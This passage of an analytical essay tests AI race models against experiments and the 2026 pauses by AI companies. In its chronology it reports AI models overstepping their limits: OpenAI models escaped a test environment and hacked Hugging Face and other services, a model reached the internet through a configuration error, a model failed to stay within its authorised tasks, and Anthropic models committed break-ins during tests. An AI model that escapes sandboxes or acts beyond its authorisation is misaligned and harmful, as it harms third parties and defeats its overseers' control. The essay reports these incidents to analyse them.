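Gan nevertheless applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race. This prediction follows from the model's assumptions, because in the model the accord could slow companies only by limiting research, and it sets no such limit. The model leaves out other effects that real audits might have, such as delaying a release or reassuring companies that their rivals are being careful.

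A more informative prediction is that if audits lead every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the companies also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. As in the two-developer game, safer development makes rushing more attractive. But the new shares add up to 100%, which leaves no computing power for customers. The model permits this because customers' payments don't enter the companies' payoffs, so moving computing power from customers to research doesn't lower a company's payoff. Real companies need that revenue, partly to pay for the computing power itself. The size of the predicted effect is therefore not credible, though its direction is worth testing.

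The model also implies that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each one's research would advance them all together. Gan notes that companies actually publish late and leave some findings out, which restores part of the competition.

### Measurements that could replace the judgments

Some of the inputs are already measurable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, equivalent to doubling every six months. It also reports that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024, research and training took about 69% of the total, according to spending reports collected by Epoch AI. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI's figures of $4.1 billion for training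 and $2.7 billion for serving users imply that training took about 60%.

These figures include safety research, so they should be compared with Gan's 55%, which is quite close. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also assumes this split, so it adds no support. The measured shares also depend on accounting. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic paid for the computing power when cloud companies served its models to customers, while OpenAI, before 2026, did not. None of these figures separates safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find the two very hard to separate, because most research will mix them.

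An independent estimate of κ would do the most to turn the calibration into a test. Economists could study how customers' spending shifts when one company releases a better model some months before its rivals. The fitted value implies that a six-month lead multiplies a company's odds of winning by about 1.6. If the estimate were 1.1, the contest would provide only about a fifth of the motive the model attributes to it, and some other motive would have to explain the rest. The test's weak point is its auxiliary assumption that a lead affects today's customer spending in the same way as it would affect who wins the future prize.

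It would also help to know how companies respond when a rival slows down. In the model, if one company cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%. If the cut is small, the others slow down when the prize is more than half of the industry's value and speed up when it is less. Gan assumes exactly half, so they do neither. Seeing whether real companies slow down or speed up would therefore give evidence about the size of the prize that the research share alone can't provide.

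Such a response is hard to interpret when companies learn from each other. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese progress might slow too, simply because there would be less to copy. In Gan's baseline, each company works only from its own findings, so a test of the model would have to look at how much computing power the rival puts into research, as well as how fast its AI improves.

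## A laboratory experiment on an AI race

Researchers can't slow down a randomly chosen AI company to see how its rivals respond, but they can do something similar with volunteers in a game. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han built such a game from a race model that Han had helped develop. They noticed the pattern in the title after the predictions they had registered in advance failed.

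### Developers that copy success

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, don't assume that developers work out an equilibrium. In their evolutionary model, virtual developers race in pairs, and those that earn little tend to copy those that earn more. If A earns $f_A$ and B earns $f_B$, A adopts B's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

where β, the intensity of selection, measures how strongly earnings guide the copying. If B earns 10 more than A, A copies B 73% of the time when β is 0.1, but only 52% of the time when β is 0.01. Now and then a developer also tries a strategy at random.

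A developer can always be Safe, always be Unsafe, or start Safe and then copy its rival's last move. Unsafe development is s times as fast, but a developer that always chooses it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Suppose the prize for finishing first matters far more than any income along the way. Han and colleagues count earnings per round, so finishing sooner counts as earning more. If the prize is worth 1 per round of a Safe race, two Safe developers get 1/2 each and two Unsafe ones get s(1 − p)/2 each. Both are therefore better off Safe when

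$$p > 1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

But an Unsafe developer facing a Safe one gets s(1 − p) and leaves its rival nothing. Copying favours Safe over Unsafe only if Safe earns more against an even mix of the two, which requires

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

At a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, Unsafe development spreads and the developers gain from it. Above 78%, Safe development spreads. Between the thresholds, Unsafe development spreads even though every developer would earn more if all were Safe. Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in this range. The range grows when more than two developers race, because a larger group is more likely to include an Unsafe developer, who then wins.

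When the prize is far off, income from each round matters more and the advice can reverse. If half of all unsafe work is found out and earns nothing that round, Safe spreads at any level of risk with the incomes Han and colleagues use. Yet two Unsafe developers would earn more than two Safe ones if the risk were below 33%. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases, but their measure of welfare covers only what developers earn and omits any harm to the public.

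### The game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Each participant played a company and raced once against another participant. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps, and then saw the other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied participants got 50 each.

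Participants also earned points in each round, by the same rule as in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). The two companies share 4 points in proportion to their speeds, and a Safe company loses 1 point for its precautions. A Safe company therefore earns 1 point against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe company earns 2.4 and 2 points against the same rivals, 1.4 more in each case.

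At the end of the race, a winner, or a participant who tied, could suffer a setback and lose all their points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The loser did not face this risk. The table gives a participant's expected points in a race of average length.

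| Participant and rival | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With these payoffs, the two calculations from the evolutionary model give thresholds of 13% and 66%. As in the original model, Unsafe should spread at 60% and Safe at 90%.

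### The predictions registered in advance

To pre-register a study, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data. This prevents them from presenting a pattern they found later as a prediction. In May 2024, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the hypothesis that participants would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk to influence their choices.

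Both predictions failed. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%. Before the race, each participant had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss for 2 or 70 points. That choice did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han note that they did not design the study to detect a difference as small as the one they found between 60% and 90%. But the theory predicts a very large difference if copying follows earnings closely. Even on the cautious assumption that partners always behave alike, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, so the experiment was easily large enough to detect a difference that large.

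The failed prediction does not refute the copying process. Participants raced only once and never saw what other pairs earned, so they had no successful strategy to copy. The prediction needed the auxiliary assumption that people already follow the strategies that copying would eventually produce. A more direct test would have participants race many times against new partners and show them which strategies had earned the most.

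After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment because an updated model predicted a clearer difference there. Participants in this treatment chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more than in either of the other treatments in a simple comparison. But the 10% data came from later sessions with different people. About 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and allowed for partners influencing each other. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that after the first round, the history of the race explains choices better than the maximum risk does. But the difference was not significant even when the analysis left out that history.

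### Patterns found afterwards

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. They label this analysis exploratory, meaning that they drew the questions from the data.

The clearest pattern was that participants followed their rivals. When a participant had last chosen Safe and the two were about level, their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (1.8 is the exponential of the coefficient, 0.607). Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would then have a 65% chance. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.002. This would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the eight coefficients tested for the race's history.

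The evidence that players react to a partner's Unsafe move with one of their own is less secure under the method that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered for studying attitudes to risk, which gives each pair its own baseline. Under that method, a partner's Unsafe move raises the odds of an Unsafe move by a factor of only 1.3, with a p-value of 0.057. Separate baselines matter because in a pair that has settled into Unsafe play, one partner's Unsafe move usually follows the other's even if neither is still reacting. But the partners may have settled there by reacting to each other, so separate baselines can also remove part of a real effect. An experimenter could resolve this by replacing one partner with a computer that chooses its moves at random.

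The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. In one specification, being further ahead made participants less likely to choose Unsafe, with a p-value of 0.048. Removing only the participant's first-round choice from that specification raised the p-value to 0.113. Eight independent tests on pure noise would have a 34% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

Both p-values also apply only to rounds that followed one in which both partners chose Safe. The next table gives the effect in all four situations, calculated from the coefficients of the more favourable specification.

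| Choices in the last round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Participant Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Participant Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

After choosing Unsafe, participants chose it again more often when they were ahead. The last three figures are sums of uncertain coefficients, so they don't establish an opposite effect, but they also don't support the general claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

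Even a firm effect of this kind wouldn't have to come from the "fear of falling behind" that Fernández Domingos and Han propose, because a calm participant who understood the rules would also choose Unsafe more often when behind. Each Unsafe choice gains a participant 1.4 points. For someone who is sure to lose, it carries no risk, because only winners suffer setbacks. For someone who is sure to win a nine-round race at a maximum risk of 90%, it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 points. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that at 90%, staying behind on purpose can be safer than winning. A participant who starts with Safe and then copies a rival that always chooses Unsafe stays half a step behind and collects about 17 points without risk, whereas matching the rival from the start yields an expected 7 points.

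### A model fitted to the same data

Fernández Domingos and Han next built a new evolutionary model. They kept the three earlier strategies and added a fourth, which starts Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move, because many participants had behaved that way. They then looked for the settings at which the model best matched the participants' behavior.

The best match had a β of 0.01, which makes copying almost independent of earnings, and a fairly high rate of random changes of strategy. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models playing the same game, reports the formal model's predictions at its main reference setting, where selection is strong. The table compares those predictions with the participants' choices and with the result when earnings have no influence.

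| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Model with strong selection | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Model with no selection | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With no selection, all four strategies are equally common, and exactly half of all choices are Unsafe whatever the risk. The participants' share of Unsafe choices was not far from half in any treatment, so weakening selection is enough to bring the model close to their behavior. A good fit at weak selection is therefore weak evidence that the incentives in the model explain what people did. The data had also influenced the choice of strategies and the value of β, so the same data can't test the model.

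The updated model made one prediction before the relevant data existed, that the 10% treatment would stand out more clearly. The result was in the predicted direction, but almost any theory would predict that people take more risks when the risk is smaller. For a sharper test, Fernández Domingos and Han could fix the model's settings and predict the share of Unsafe choices at a new maximum risk, such as 30%. Even a correct prediction wouldn't support the claim about falling behind, because none of the four strategies depends on who is ahead.

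### A test of competitive pressure

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should concentrate on reducing competitive pressure and promoting cooperation, "rather than only individual risk". But they acknowledge that every participant faced the same competition and only the maximum risk varied, so the experiment can't show what happens when competition weakens. The failure to find an effect of raising the risk from 60% to 90% also doesn't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because participants may have found the risk hard to calculate or may not have cared much about £2.

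The recommendation may still be right, and a new treatment could test it. Half of the pairs would play for a 100-point prize that goes to the winner. In the other half, each partner would get 50 points whoever was ahead, which would keep the total prize the same but remove most of the reason to outpace the rival. In both versions, setbacks would have to be possible for losers as well as winners, so that the versions differed only in competition.

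Suppose the maximum risk is 60%, the race lasts nine rounds and both partners plan to choose Safe in every round. Each would then get 59 points. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that participant wins the race but has a 6.7% chance of a setback. The switch raises their expected points from 59 to 103 if the winner takes the whole prize, but lowers them to 56 if the prize is split evenly.

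If competitive pressure matters, participants should choose Unsafe less often when they split the prize. If they choose it about equally often in both versions, that would count against the recommendation, at least for this game. About 90 pairs in each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, so the test would need about as many people as the original experiment. This time the experimenters should randomly assign pairs to the two versions within the same sessions.

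### Followers in patent races

The effect of falling behind needs a separate test, because participants' own choices in the AI race affected who took the lead. A participant inclined to choose Unsafe gets ahead by doing so and then tends to choose it again. An experimenter can reduce this problem by giving one participant a head start, as experiments on patent races have done. In those experiments, competitors pay to make progress and the first to finish wins a prize.

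In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), participants each ran ten races, some starting level and some with one competitor ahead. In every period they chose no, low or high effort, and more effort cost more. In equilibrium, level competitors should both choose high effort, and anyone two or more steps behind should give up. Participants did put in the most effort when level, but they put in less when leading and the least when behind.

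An older experiment found no such advantage for leaders. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known patent-race model by Harris and Vickers. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only slightly behind, and a wider gap did not bring the race closer to a monopoly, although the model predicted that it would. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted, and Zizzo concluded that the theory had only limited support.

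Falling behind was associated with less effort in one patent race and had no clear effect in the other, whereas Fernández Domingos and Han report that it encourages speed. One likely reason is that speed costs money in a patent race, so a follower with little hope of winning saves money by slowing down. In the AI game, the faster option pays more in every round. Real AI developers face both situations, since computing power is expensive but a shorter safety test saves money. A company that fell far behind might therefore cut its research and its testing at the same time. A model that represents research and testing as a single choice of speed couldn't predict that.

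### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported how seven language models played the two-player game, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

A model could choose Unsafe about as often as people did on average and still behave quite differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and people used all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed one of three patterns 95% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 followed only two. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, and its overall average of 33% implies that it rarely did so at 60% either. These choices earn the most when both players act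 alike, as two copies of one model do, whereas people had to guess what a stranger would do.

It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The check did not cover the seven models in the main comparison, which may do better. They also tested some models with invented personalities. For most of these, telling the model to play a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, whereas people's own attitudes to risk made almost no difference to their choices.

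Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human participants here, though the results matter in their own right if companies let such systems make competitive decisions. Pham and colleagues also reanalysed the human data and reproduced the original coefficients almost exactly. This confirms the original calculations but does not replicate the experiment, because it uses the same data. They then tried to predict people's choices from both partners' last moves, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round. The predictions scored 54% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, so most of what people did remains unexplained.

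### Volunteers and companies

The best argument for such experiments is that they can give people exactly the payoffs that a race model assumes. Nobody knows what an AI company would gain by finishing first, but every participant knew that the prize was 100 points. If people don't respond to incentives as a model predicts even when they can see them on the screen, the model's assumptions about behaviour deserve less trust outside the laboratory too. The people who run companies may also react to rivals much as volunteers do.

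The opposite argument is that a company has analysts, months to think and billions of dollars at stake, so it may respond to risks that a volunteer ignores during a 20-minute task. It also has investors, regulators and a reputation to consider. In the game, an unsafe winner harms only itself, whereas an accident with a powerful AI system could harm millions of people who had no part in the race. The button labels, "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", may also have made some participants more cautious than the payoffs alone would have. These differences bias the results in different directions, so nobody can correct for them by adjusting the results up or down.

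These objections apply most strongly to the level of unsafe play. Volunteers chose Unsafe 56% of the time, but that is no reason to expect a similar rate from companies. A change in behaviour, such as less unsafe play when the prize is split, is more likely to carry over to companies because it depends less on how cautious people are to begin with. Researchers can also test how much the results depend on who is playing. Hill and Stein gave their survey experiment to working scientists, and someone could likewise run the split-prize game with people who decide when AI products are ready for release. The volunteers' results would be better evidence about companies if both groups responded similarly to the split prize, and a poor guide even to the individuals who make these decisions if they didn't.

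## What the pauses of 2026 can test

Several AI companies slowed down for a while in 2026, which gives researchers something to explain with race models. At the World Economic Forum that January, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and use a race model to study what makes a joint stop so hard.

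### A race that firms can leave

In the model, each of two equal firms develops a dangerous technology at a fixed speed until it decides to stop, after which it can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, but only while at least one firm is still developing. During that time, the disaster rate, λ, depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies.

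Suppose the firms are level after developing for a time t. Let g be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit. If the firm continues for a moment longer, all its future profits grow at the rate g, but it risks losing them at the rate λ. So even if its rival stood still, the firm would want to stop once

$$\lambda(t) \ge g(t).$$

If g is 30% a year and λ starts at 5% a year and doubles every year, the firm reaches this point after about 2.6 years.

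If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where more progress wouldn't pay even against a rival that stands still. Suppose both are still developing when they reach that point. If A stops, B sees it and stops too, because continuing no longer pays. A therefore loses nothing by stopping first. A can't gain by continuing either, because even if B stood still, which is the best case for A, the risk would outweigh the extra profit. Competition may still take the firms further than a monopolist would go.

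### When a stop goes unnoticed

The argument depends on B noticing immediately that A has stopped. Suppose instead that B learns of the stop after a random delay that averages 1/ω. Until then, B pulls ahead and the risk of disaster continues. If the delay is long enough, each does better to race for as long as the other does. Never stopping is then an equilibrium, and the race continues until disaster occurs.

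Fudenberg and Koh work out how slow the news must be in a version where all the rates are constant. Let r be the rate at which firms discount the future, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. With λ above α, so that both firms would already like to stop together, endless racing is an equilibrium if

$$\omega < \frac{r\alpha}{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}.$$

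If r is 10% a year, α is 30%, β is 25% and λ is 50%, the right-hand side is 1/15, so a stop would have to stay hidden for more than 15 years on average. Even if λ were barely above α, the figure would be about eight years. With numbers like these, slow news of a stop can't alone explain a race between companies that watch each other as closely as AI developers do.

Faster news rules out endless racing, but it tempts each firm to hold out for a while in the hope that the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels fast enough, the firms overshoot the ceiling by an average time roughly proportional to the delay in news.

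### When the rival may never stop

Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm believes there is a probability p, its trust, that the other is willing to stop under the right conditions. Otherwise the other will never stop, whatever happens. Keep the numbers above and let news take four years on average. Measured in years of current profit, a joint stop is worth 10 to each firm and endless racing is worth 1.82. A firm that stops first gets 3.18 if its rival is willing to follow and 1.18 if it isn't. Going first therefore beats endless racing if

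$$3.18p + 1.18(1-p) > 1.82,$$

which requires p to be above 32%.

Stopping together at an agreed moment takes less trust, because a willing rival then stops immediately. The temptation is to race on until news confirms that the rival really has stopped, which is worth 6.36 if it has. Resisting this temptation pays if

$$10p + 1.18(1-p) > 6.36p + 1.82(1-p),$$

or when p is above 15%. Below 15%, both firms race forever in every equilibrium. Between 15% and 32%, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 32%, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, although two willing firms may still fail to stop. At 50% trust, the chance of that is at most 22%.

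The table applies the formulas of Fudenberg and Koh to other delays.

| Average delay before a rival notices a stop | Firms always race if trust is below | Endless racing is not an equilibrium if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 15% | 32% |
| 2 years | 20% | 20% |
| 1 year | 13% | 13% |
| 1 month | 8% | 8% |

Faster news can make stopping harder before it makes it easier. At 17% trust, the firms might stop together when news takes four years. When it takes two, each firm loses so little by waiting for confirmation that a joint stop fails, and they always race. When it takes one, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Speeding up news further adds little, since even instant news would only lower the trust needed to stop first to 7%.

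### The record from February to September

On 24 February, Anthropic introduced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

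In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Smaller training runs continued. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, a later OpenAI post.

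Anthropic also slowed part of its work. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By then it had also disclosed break-ins by its models during tests. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that month to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake, but he noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do either.

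In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, and for coordination among companies in democratic countries and with other governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, pointed to a delay Meta had chosen for itself.

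In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and on 20 September the company stopped training its most capable models. A week later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks during tests. On 29 September, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

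### October to December

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company first had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments, and they found several, including routes to the live internet. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

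Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan repost that also quotes critics of Anthropic, counts four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had also postponed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Amodei told readers no incident had prompted this. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety work and more than 100 other employees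 would follow, but that smaller research runs continued.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

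### Do companies slow down only if their rivals do?

The simplest claim to take from Fudenberg and Koh is that no company will slow down to its own real disadvantage unless it expects its rivals to slow down too.

| Event | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Fits |
| OpenAI pauses training after its models attack others (July and August) | Contradicts |
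| Anthropic pauses some training environments (August) | Contradicts, if it acted before it knew of OpenAI's pause |
| Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's promise and the accord (September) | Fits this claim and almost any other |
| OpenAI pauses again and shelves a model (September) | Contradicts |
| Google releases four models (October and November) | Fits, but weakly |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | Contradicts most clearly |

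The February change fits even better with the static race models, in which a large lead lets a company take more safety precautions. Anthropic responded to its distance from its competitors, whereas a company in Fudenberg and Koh's model responds to whether its rival has stopped.

Google's releases are weak evidence about what it did after learning of OpenAI's pauses. They look like the behaviour of a company that races while others pause, but companies train models months before releasing them, so a slowdown in Google's training in September might not have affected its releases by November.

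Anthropic's delay is the hardest event to reconcile with the claim. OpenAI had resumed training almost two months before the announcement, Google was releasing models, and by Amodei's account no incident had forced the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker. Outsiders may think the delay hurt Anthropic less than that suggests. In Gan's calibrated model, falling six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals lowers a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 31%.

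These events count against the claim but not against the full model. In the model, a firm that trusts its rival enough gains by going first in the hope that the rival will follow. A defender of the model can therefore infer that Anthropic trusts its rivals. If Anthropic had raced on, the defender could have inferred that it didn't trust them, or that it thought the risk was still below the ceiling. As with the turnout equation, testing the model requires measuring these beliefs before seeing what the companies do.

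The accord is no more informative. Gan predicts that it won't slow the race, and OpenAI did resume training two days after signing it. But OpenAI had stopped to fix its security, and would presumably have resumed afterwards even without the accord.

### Pauses that end

Stops in the model are permanent, but every completed pause of 2026 was short. The ceiling depends on that permanence. A firm can safely stop when its rival does because it knows the rival won't start again. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarts for future work and note that allowing them would raise the separate problem of how firms sustain restraint.

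News about a temporary pause can also go out of date. OpenAI's two-week pause in August had already ended when the company described it. Its September pause ended on 1 October, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company announced the restart on Friday, 23 October. For three weeks, a rival that relied on OpenAI's announcements would have thought OpenAI was still paused. If the rival had stopped in response, it would have stopped alone. A sensible company might therefore ignore short pauses even if it would join a permanent stop.

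Another mismatch is that firms in the model can only go at full speed or stop. Amodei wants companies to go more slowly but calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the part of the model where coordination matters, both firms would rather stop together than continue. Amodei's remark at Davos suggested that Anthropic was in that position, but his November essay suggests that it isn't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms can change speed at any moment, better fits what the companies are doing. It also predicts that they will slow down when they come to believe the danger is greater, as they might after an alarming incident.

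### Other reasons to slow down

Most of the pauses followed incidents, so the companies may simply have been repairing their own faults. In the basic model, the risk depends only on the leading technology, so a firm can't reduce it by stopping while an equally advanced rival continues. But the danger OpenAI faced in July came from its own agents in its own test environment, so the company could reduce it whatever Google or Anthropic did. It would have had good reason to pause even without a competitor. An appendix to *Racing to Ruin* covers a version in which each firm at the frontier adds to the risk, which is closer to this situation.

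Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a repair, but Amodei had already given two reasons for slowing down in September. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the Hugging Face attack, and he urged every company to act as if the attack had happened to it. An incident can thus influence a company months later by changing its leaders' beliefs about the risk that all the companies share.

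Commercial motives could also explain the pauses. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti 2026) suggests that an expensive race to build the largest models may be a poor sales pitch. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after listing on the stock market, and its shares rose by about 8% on the morning of the announcement (Parekh 2026, *AI*). If investors reward caution, delay costs a company less than race models assume. But a single morning's price reflects all the day's news, and the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

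Public statements are too easy to make to settle the matter. A company that wants to slow down would support slowing down, as Altman has, but so would one that wants its rivals to. Waiting 14 days doesn't require a company to give up much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the wait inadequate, and over the six further generations of models he imagines, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Amodei himself wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for each model. Idle computers and reassigned engineers are better evidence than any of these promises. OpenAI estimates, for instance, that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the runs it monitors.

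### Rivals without an incident

The explanations make different predictions about who slows down after one company has an incident, and when.

| Why companies slow down | Who slows down | When |
|---|---|---|
| To join a rival that has stopped | Its competitors | After they learn of the stop |
| To repair their own faults | Only the company with the incident | After the incident |
| Because they now fear a shared disaster more | All the companies | After they learn of the incident |
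| To please customers, investors or regulators | Those with the most to gain from a good reputation | Around listings, sales and new laws |

Companies without an incident of their own are therefore the most informative. If they carry on as before, the first and third explanations lose support. If they slow down, the date helps show what they were reacting to. The attack on Hugging Face was in July and OpenAI disclosed its training pause on 18 August, so a rival that slowed down in late July was reacting to the attack, while one that waited until late August may have been reacting to the pause.

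The evidence from 2026 doesn't allow this comparison. Anthropic had its own incidents that summer. It also paused training for several weeks, but the pause may have begun before 18 August, in which case Anthropic wasn't following OpenAI. Google might serve as the comparison, but its releases don't show how much it was training. Meta delayed a model over safety and security, but a researcher would need to know when Meta decided to do so and whether it had found a fault.

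### Evaluators inside companies

Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has begun working with some. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that the evaluators would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with some restrictions. In the model, they could raise ω, and so could OpenAI's plan to publish how well its models predict text, a rough measure of their progress.

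The model gives only a modest reason to expect this to help, because news of a pause already seems to travel within weeks. In the illustration above, replacing a one-month delay with instant news lowers the trust that firms need only from 8% to 7%. So if companies behave very differently once evaluators arrive, faster news is probably not the cause. The evaluators may be finding faults that companies have to fix. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October. Or the evaluators may be raising rivals' trust by showing them that a company would stop if its safeguards failed.

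Researchers could separate these effects by comparing evaluators who work under different disclosure rules. Suppose some may report only to the company and a regulator, while others may also tell competitors immediately when a large training run stops. If evaluators help mainly by finding faults, both arrangements should lead to more pauses at the company where they work. If they help mainly by informing rivals, only the second should lead to more pauses there, and it should also affect the rivals. Companies choose when to admit evaluators and on what terms, so the comparison would be more convincing if a regulator set the terms or the starting dates.

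### How much a few cases can show

A sceptic can object that a handful of events can fit any model. The events of 2026 are also not all independent, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose each of six events is twice as likely if companies respond to incidents as it is if they respond to rivals. If the six were independent, together they would multiply the odds that companies respond to incidents by 64. But if five of them trace back to the attack on Hugging Face, those five count for little more than one, and the odds rise by a factor of about four.

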